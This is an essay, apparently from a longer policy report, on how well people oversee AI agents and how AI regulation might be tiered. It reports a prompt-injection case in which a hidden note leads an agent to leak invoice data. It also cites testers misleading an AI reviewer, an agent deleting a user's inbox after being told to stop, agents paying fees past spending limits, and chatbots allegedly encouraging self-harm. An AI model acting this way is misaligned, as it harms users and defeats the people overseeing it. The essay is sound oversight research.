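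### What a 97 percent approval rate can hide

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous, and users approve 97 percent of the total. Their 300 rejections could include all 100 dangerous requests or none. OpenAI uses a second AI to decide on some of Codex's requests in place of the user. It approves about 99 percent, more than Claude Code's users do, yet Trębacz and colleagues report that it refused 90.3 percent of the test cases in which an agent went too far.

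To tell sound approvals from careless ones, a developer could have independent experts check a random sample of requests, as a regulator could with insurers' denials. The developer could then calculate separate approval rates for safe and dangerous requests. It would also help to know whether users take longer over complicated commands and open the details before deciding.

A more direct test is to plant a dangerous request and see whether people approve it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. Anthropic's own AI reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

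The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention as requests pile up. Testers who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline.

The test probably understates how careful people are with their own work, because the testers used an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that fewer interruptions are safe, since it says business customers who use its automatic mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. But even if the true catch rate were several times the measured 13.6 percent, people could still miss most dangerous commands.

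Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A developer who widens an agent's permissions because of a long run of approvals may be mistaking fatigue for trust.

### What users see when they decide

Careful users can still approve a dangerous step if the request leaves out what makes it dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The request seems harmless because the recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary.

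The researchers asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four versions of the approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
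| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Participants caught 45 percent of unsafe requests with the barest screen and about 76 percent with the fullest. Their approval of safe requests fell much less, which means that they were telling safe requests from unsafe ones rather than just refusing more. Most of the improvement came from extra information, and the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. On average, half the requests participants saw were unsafe. They would probably be less alert at work, where unsafe requests are rare.

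In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the participants had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

| Arrangement | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
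|---|---|---|
| The user decides on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI lets some actions through and asks the user about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user sets "allow", "ask" or "never" rules in advance | 10.9 | About 40% |

In the second group, the AI sent all seven unrequested actions to the user for approval, so any that went ahead did so because the user approved them. Fewer requests did not make people more careful, although the sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, which left little time for fatigue. In the third group, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

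Some of these approvals were reasonable. For example, 88 percent of the first group allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. People may also have decided they wanted the lounge pass. The study is therefore better evidence of how well approval keeps an agent to its original task than of how often people approve something harmful.

Better displays can also make users overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies in which people checked the record of an agent's steps. Participants missed small errors with important effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

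The timing of the request may matter as much as its content. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions when people supervised them through a plan, but people were not correspondingly better at correcting the problematic actions that did occur. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), pausing for confirmation during a task took less total time than one check at the end, especially when the agent went wrong early. In that study, 81 percent of participants believed that the pauses reduced errors, which is weaker evidence than a count of the errors.

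### More to check than a clinician has

Clinicians miss many of a program's errors, and agents' users have a harder job in several ways. A radiologist gets one suggestion per scan, while Claude Code's users, according to Anthropic, had to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. In an illustration from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of an agent's 10,000 actions would need a person's approval. If each approval took 33 seconds, the median for the fullest screen in Hossain's study, all 720 would take more than six and a half hours. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who has limited capacity and gets tired, and finds that sending people too many requests can reduce safety. An attacker could exploit this by flooding a reviewer with harmless requests before sending a dangerous one.

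It can also take a person hours to check work that an agent finished in minutes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without causing an error message. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the defects, and others misread evidence of them.

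Programmers have some advantages over clinicians, because they can run tests and restore an earlier version of their code. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes software unusually easy to supervise, and that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take as much expertise as producing it. Figures from coding agents may therefore overstate how well people supervise an agent that pays invoices or manages prescriptions.

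### From approving to watching

As users gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer steps individually but interrupt more often. Anthropic found that users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent, letting it work and stepping in when necessary.

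This is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how often users catch mistakes. In a sample of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of cases. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent, the user already had enough help. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more corrections.

When a person can interrupt an agent but no longer checks its actions beforehand, a law that grades agents by directness would have to count their output as supervised rather than approved. Interrupting an agent can prevent its next action, but it doesn't restore a file the agent has already deleted.

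As with the accounts-payable agent, the grade depends on each customer's settings, and even the default can change quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic made review by a second AI the default in Claude Code for most of its subscribers. A regulator who had put Claude Code in a lighter tier in July because it asked for approval would have had to reconsider.

Output should count as supervised only if somebody is actually watching. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, long enough for the user to leave. According to a primer published by the Social Science Research Council and based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, oversight requires knowledge of the system, a sufficient view of its actions, meaningful control and timely intervention. If the user of an accounts-payable agent sees each payment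 only after it has left the bank, they can't intervene in time, so the output is autonomous.

Following what an agent does is difficult even for people who try. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. Supervising an agent made participants less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, mainly because they often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

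Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its later experiment with planted commands supports this. But its alternative, that people should be "in a position to effectively monitor and intervene", would be easy to claim without achieving. A regulator would need to test whether people can intervene, for instance by planting a harmful action in a supervised session and recording whether the user stops it in time.

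### Limits, delays and audits

Developers and their customers can also reduce harm without asking for approval at each step.

| Measure | Effect on the catch rate | Effect on the harm from errors nobody catches |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on permissions | Stops every action the system recognises as forbidden, but no permitted ones | None for permitted actions |
| Reversible actions | None by itself | Lower, if somebody notices in time to undo them |
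| Delays | Higher, if somebody checks during the delay | None |
| Spending caps | Stops payments above the cap | Limited to the cap |
| Sampled audits | Slightly higher if the audit comes before the action, otherwise none | Lower only if later corrections help |

**Permission limits** don't depend on anyone's attention. By default, Codex has no network access and can usually work only in the user's current project folder, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In the illustration from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay within such limits and need no review. How well the limits work depends on how well the software recognises what an action does. Yan used a language model to sort agents' tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting. In a simulation, a rule that should have blocked a whole category failed to stop 14 percent of the tools in it.

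If an action is **reversible**, people can still fix a mistake they discover late. In a sample of about a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, but Claude classified the actions, and nearly half were in software engineering. The share could be much higher among agents that send emails or payments. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval requests should show whether the user could undo the action, so that people can focus on those they can't undo.

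There is only indirect evidence that **delays** help. The participants who missed actions on a fast-changing screen might have caught more with extra time, but the experiment did not test this.

A spending cap written in an agent's instructions protects the user much less than one the bank enforces. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested web agents against online fraud and found that some treated the user's stated spending limit as permission to pay unexpected fees or private individuals. After expressing a concern about a payment, agents still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 cases, and a stated budget had no clear connection with whether they did.

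Sampled audits catch few errors directly. If auditors examine 5 percent of actions and recognise 90 percent of the errors among them, they find 4.5 percent of all errors, usually after the damage is done. Audits are more useful for measuring how well other checks work. Anthropic had a model re-grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in which a second AI reviewed the actions. The difference may not be due to the reviewer, because users chose the mode themselves and flagged sessions are not typical. A random sample would give a better estimate.

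Reviewing related actions together is a compromise between approving every action and auditing occasionally. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the user all its changes at once. This could make connections between steps easier to see, but it only suits work the user can still undo.

### A second AI as the reviewer

A second AI can examine every risky action, and it has the highest measured catch rates of any alternative. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, its block rate did not fall in long sessions. The AI missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers stopped only six of those, so adding their decisions to the AI's would have helped very little.

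The AI reviewer did less well on real mistakes, missing 17 percent (about nine) of 52 cases in which an agent inside Anthropic had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not clearly permit overwriting the project's history. The reviewer also blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions.

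The second AI's independence depends partly on what it reads. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before the reviewer sees the record, so that the agent can't persuade it that a dangerous step is safe. The reviewer still comes from the same company as the agent and may miss the same problems. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving some commands, and warn that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless. The developer Simon Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constant confirmation, but points out that 11 percent of the planted commands still got past it.

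The number of dangerous actions stopped also depends on whether the user or the AI reviewer makes the final decision. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous, and the reviewer flags nine of them along with 40 harmless ones. If all 49 go to the user, who rejects only 54 percent of the dangerous ones, as in Yan's second group, about five of the ten are stopped, compared with nine if the reviewer's decision were final. Claude Code and Codex usually return a refusal to the agent rather than asking the user, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. That keeps the user from overruling a correct refusal out of habit, but it gives the agent another attempt, and the reviewer has to recognise the danger again if the new approach is no safer.

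Both companies advise against relying completely on the second AI. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice makes most sense if those changes are rare enough for people to read each one properly.

### Stopping an agent mid-task

Some proposals would guarantee that a person can stop an agent at any time, whether or not it asks for approval. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed seven rules for running AI models inside companies, including an "emergency brake". According to Constantin's *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (2026), this means an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) reports that he also argued that companies should not simply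 rely on model makers' assurances.

Microsoft had published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models a month earlier. The code is meant to keep people in control and to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, September 2026).

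Training a model to accept shutdown is useful, but a company also needs a way to stop a model that doesn't follow instructions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. A reliable method would cut off the agent's access to the mailbox or the bank instead of sending it another message.

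Being able to stop an agent limits how long a mistake continues, but it doesn't prevent the first error. Suppose an agent starts paying 600 invoices into a criminal's account, one per second. If the clerk stops it after two minutes, 120 payments have gone out and 480 have not. If the agent had instead made a single payment of $40,000, being able to stop it would have made no difference. It also helps little when nobody is there to stop the agent. Anthropic mentions that the company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has people review the finished work in the morning.

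Requiring that people can stop an agent at any time is therefore a sensible minimum for every agent that can act, but it is a poor reason to put one agent in a less regulated tier than another. The rule should also specify what happens after the stop, because an agent that halts halfway through moving a database could leave both copies unusable. Automated insulin pumps already have a safe fallback, which is to deliver insulin at a preset background rate.

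## Harms that directness does not measure, and other ways to set tiers

A system based on directness would put a model that only answers questions in the lightest tier, because a person has to read each answer and decide what to do with it. A way to stop an agent would not help with such a model, because the model never acts. But some of its answers may contribute to a death, or cost millions of people a little money each. Whether the lightest tier is a mistake in these cases depends on how the harm comes about.

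### When the reader intends the harm

If a model correctly explains how to overcome an obstacle in making a biological weapon, the formula for expected harm gives zero because the answer contains no error. The formula assumes that readers want to stop harmful outputs and sometimes fail to notice them, but a reader who wants to build the weapon will use the answer because it is correct.

The severity axis of the medical grid doesn't solve this. Even if a regulator rated severity by the worst harm the information could cause instead of by the patient's condition, software that informs about a critical matter would only reach Category II of four.

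Directness can even put the less dangerous system in the stricter tier. An agent that runs experiments in a university laboratory without human approval would be in a stricter tier than a public chatbot, yet the university controls the agent's materials, while the chatbot answers anyone who asks. Some checks remain after the chatbot answers. For example, a company that makes DNA to order may screen its customers, but an attacker will look for a supplier that doesn't.

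The harm such an answer adds also depends on what the reader could have found without it. A regulator can learn this only by testing the model, because the maker's stated purpose and the number of human checks don't show what information the model can provide.

### Chatbots and vulnerable users

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had had sexualised conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Other families also sued. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes one of their cases, in which a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and suggested that murdering parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time.

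The chatbots look like software that informs, since they only wrote messages, yet they were highly direct because directness depends on independent checks and there were hardly any here. Only the teenager's own judgement stood between a message and what the teenager did next, and the families alleged that the conversations had damaged that judgement.

An output can also remove an existing check. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) reports that Bowen Wan's parents sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its GPT-4o model drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure medicine and told her to hide it from her doctors. Wan died. If the allegation is true, the model only gave advice, but that advice denied her doctors the chance to catch the error.

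Applying the severity axis could resolve the objection in these cases. Suicide risk and uncontrolled epilepsy are both critical conditions, so an app sold to treat either would be near the top of IMDRF's grid. But Character.AI sold entertainment, and the grid covers only products with a medical purpose. The gap comes more from relying on the maker's intended purpose than from ignoring severity.

Both axes also miss harm that builds up over months, because the grid and the formula treat each output separately. A user can become dependent on a chatbot over a long conversation even if no single message is wrong.

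### The same mistake, given to millions

Suppose a chatbot tells 10 million people the same wrong income threshold for a tax credit. Nine in ten notice the mistake or don't act on it, and the other million lose $50 each, for a total of $50 million. Now suppose a payment agent makes 10,000 payments that nobody reviews, and 1 percent are wrong and lose $2,000 each. The total loss is $200,000, or 1/250 as much, although the agent acts much more directly than the chatbot.

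The severity axis doesn't help here, because a $50 loss isn't serious. Neither axis includes the number of outputs, the first factor in the formula for expected harm. Directness is still relevant, because the loss would be smaller if more users checked the answer, but it is an incomplete measure of the harm.

Shared mistakes also weaken the checks. Someone who doubts the chatbot's answer may ask a friend, but the friend's opinion isn't independent if it comes from the same chatbot. But a mistake that reaches millions is also more likely to attract attention, and the developer can correct it for everyone at once.

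Reach matters even when a harm is rare. State attorneys general counted more than 21 million American accounts on Character.AI, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). If only one in 10,000 of those minors were seriously harmed, that would be 210 children.

### Tiers by area of use

The EU AI Act's high-risk list groups systems by what is at stake for the people they affect. A hiring program is on the list even if a recruiter makes every final decision. Under a rule based only on directness, the same program could be exempt from most duties, though its influence might keep someone from getting a job. Supporters of rules based on stakes argue that they leave developers free to experiment and regulate the technology only where it is used.

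The list takes little account of how a system produces its effects, apart from the exemption for minor tasks in Article 6(3). Lawmakers also have to foresee which uses will matter. Companion chatbots aren't on the list as such, and neither are agents that pay suppliers. The Act partly covers companion chatbots through a separate ban on any system, even one that only talks, that exploits a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm.

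In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules on use can be more burdensome than rules on models, because many more organisations have to comply. They cite a Texas bill, under consideration until March 2025, that covered anything with a material effect on access to a job or service. A small business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They also point out that users can rarely detect dangerous tendencies, such as deception, that a model acquired in training.

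A directness test would be a sensible way to narrow such a law. The social media algorithm affects who applies, but people still read the applications, so it should be subject to lighter duties than software that rejects candidates before anyone reads their applications.

### Tiers by capability or computing power

Capability rules apply before anyone knows how people will use a model. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate models on other grounds, including the number of users, which would help address mistakes that reach millions of people.

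CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* sets out the case for thresholds based on training compute. Compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, and it is relatively easy to measure. Training a frontier model also costs so much that a compute threshold automatically exempts small developers.

But training compute has become a weaker guide to a model's abilities. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which answers better when it uses more computing power on each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. Caputo (2025) warns that rules based on compute will work less well if scaling up initial training stops driving progress. Developers could also dispute what counts toward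 a threshold, such as the computing power used to generate training data.

The US government's 2026 arrangements try to measure capability itself. An executive order signed on 2 June told agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the NSA's director decides which models are covered. Developers were to give the government up to 30 days of access to those models before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

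The order describes the scheme as voluntary and disclaims any mandatory licence. But the administration soon withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing regime. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July. The administration reportedly finalised the framework in August without publishing it, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) finds it unclear which models the framework covers.

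A test of hacking ability predicts hacking risk better than training compute does, but a model can pass it and still contain dangerous knowledge of biology or harm a lonely teenager. If the threshold is secret, developers can't plan for it and outsiders can't judge whether it makes sense. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules based on a model's dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties. Government testing reduces that incentive but doesn't remove it, since developers still know their models best.

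Rules based on a model's capability can cover a powerful model that people use only as a reference tool, which a directness rule might exempt. But unlike directness rules, they do not take into account whether a customer has connected a mediocre model to a bank account.

### Tiers by developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the companies that build the most powerful systems. Their sample law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They compare these companies to banks, where a safe product can become risky overnight if internal processes fail. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can assess it as a product.

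The alternative approach covers risks that exist before any output reaches a customer. A company might use an unreleased model to build its successors, or let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm. Rules based on directness can in principle apply to a company's internal agents, but not to theft, which involves no output.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes partway towards this approach. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Because the law combines a compute threshold with one for company size, it shares some of the difficulties of measuring compute.

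By August 2026, three states had passed laws on frontier safety frameworks, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. This criticism concerns what the laws require of developers, and lawmakers could strengthen those duties without changing which companies the laws cover.

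A high threshold for large developers protects start-ups from paperwork, but it can also exempt a small company with a large and vulnerable audience, however well the duties are written. Millions of people used Character.AI's chatbots, yet the company had about 70 employees in 2025 and between $50 million and $100 million in assets when it filed for bankruptcy. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold would almost certainly have left it out, and so would SB 53's revenue test.

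### Liability after harm

Liability does not require tiers, because a person who suffers harm can sue whether the system advised or acted. The prospect of paying damages also gives developers a reason to be careful about dangers that lawmakers did not foresee. The Character.AI cases are the best test so far of how liability applies to a product that only generates conversation.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". That distinction suits companion chatbots, but it could weaken liability for harm from dangerous technical knowledge, because that harm comes from the information itself.

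The judge was also not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbots' output as speech that the US constitution protects. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without such protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what information AI may provide. That concern is a reason to keep duties on informative outputs light, whether or not readers catch errors. It applies most strongly to rules on what a chatbot may discuss, and much less to requirements for age checks or a way to reach crisis services.

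In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed some of the company's technology, agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others. The cases never went to trial, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused any of the deaths or injuries. The defendants did not disclose the terms, and Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings.

The lawsuits probably changed the product. Character.AI added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources, and in October 2025 it announced a ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, a year after Garcia sued and longer after her son died. Regulators were also investigating by then, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

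Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). A buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence and other assets. Both sales needed the court's approval, and the company wrote in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the platform would keep running without the accounts of under-18s. Liability deters a company only up to what it can lose, and the $52 million from these two bids would cover little of the harm if a product had injured thousands of people.

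OpenAI has more to lose and faces many more claims. Eight state attorneys general sued it on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reports that families' lawsuits over deaths were still under way in San Francisco on 1 December. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, one of the best-known cases.

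Liability also requires a victim who knows what caused the harm. A rejected job applicant seldom knows this, and someone who lost $50 to bad tax advice may not bother to find out. Directness rules can require a check in advance, without anyone having to prove what caused a harm.

### Two systems under every rule

Suppose a company with $5 billion in revenue uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a strong model that has no tools and only answers questions. A start-up with 20 employees sells a much weaker model that immediately pays suppliers' invoices of up to $40,000 each.

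| Rule | Strong model that answers questions | Weak model that pays invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Directness alone | Lightest tier | Heaviest tier |
| AI Act, high-risk list | Only if its provider intends a listed use | No, because paying suppliers isn't listed |
| AI Act, systemic risk | Presumed to be covered | Not covered |
| US prerelease access | Covered if it exceeds the NSA's threshold for hacking | Not covered |
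| California SB 53 | Heaviest duties | No duties |
| Liability | After harm that a victim can trace to an answer | After a loss, which bank records make easy to trace |

Directness ranks the two systems in the opposite order from compute and developer size, and the high-risk list may include neither system. The conflict is greatest for the strong model, which a directness rule would exempt because a person reads every answer.

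Combining the scores into one number makes things worse, because very different models can end up with the same duties. Suppose a regulator grades capability and directness from 1 to 3 and adds the grades. The strong model gets 3 + 1 and the weak one 1 + 3, so both fall in the middle tier. If the regulator used the higher grade instead, both would fall in the top tier, and the start-up would have to test an invoice program for knowledge of biological weapons.

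It makes more sense to attach each duty to the property that makes it necessary:

| Property | Duty | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Independent tests before release, safeguards against misuse and protection from theft | Yes | No |
| Consequential actions with few independent checks | Payment caps, a hold on new accounts and tests of any human reviewer | No | Yes |
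| Very large number of users | Monitoring for repeated mistakes, and a duty to correct them and warn users | If widely used | No |
| Conversations with minors or people in crisis | Age checks, crisis support and tests of long conversations | If open to the public | No |

Under this rule, having a human read the output would exempt the developer only from duties that the reader can take over. A chemist who uses the strong model as a reference can check its facts, so the developer doesn't need to add an approval step for each answer. But the chemist can't stop someone else from misusing the same model, so the developer must still test it before release. Character.AI would have had duties under the last two rows, though it was neither a large developer nor an agent maker.

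Small companies would have to check four properties instead of one, but most of their products would have none of them. If a customer connected the strong model to a bank account, the duties for both systems would apply. The developer would already have tested the model, and the customer would have to set the payment limits, much as when companies grade an agent by its actions.

Some dangerous combinations of models would still go unassessed. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Each might look acceptable alone, but the agent could use the weaker model's knowledge. A rule that covers the developer as a whole can require it to assess the pair. But if the two models came from different companies and a customer connected them, neither developer would know about the combination, and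 a customer with bad intentions would not report it.
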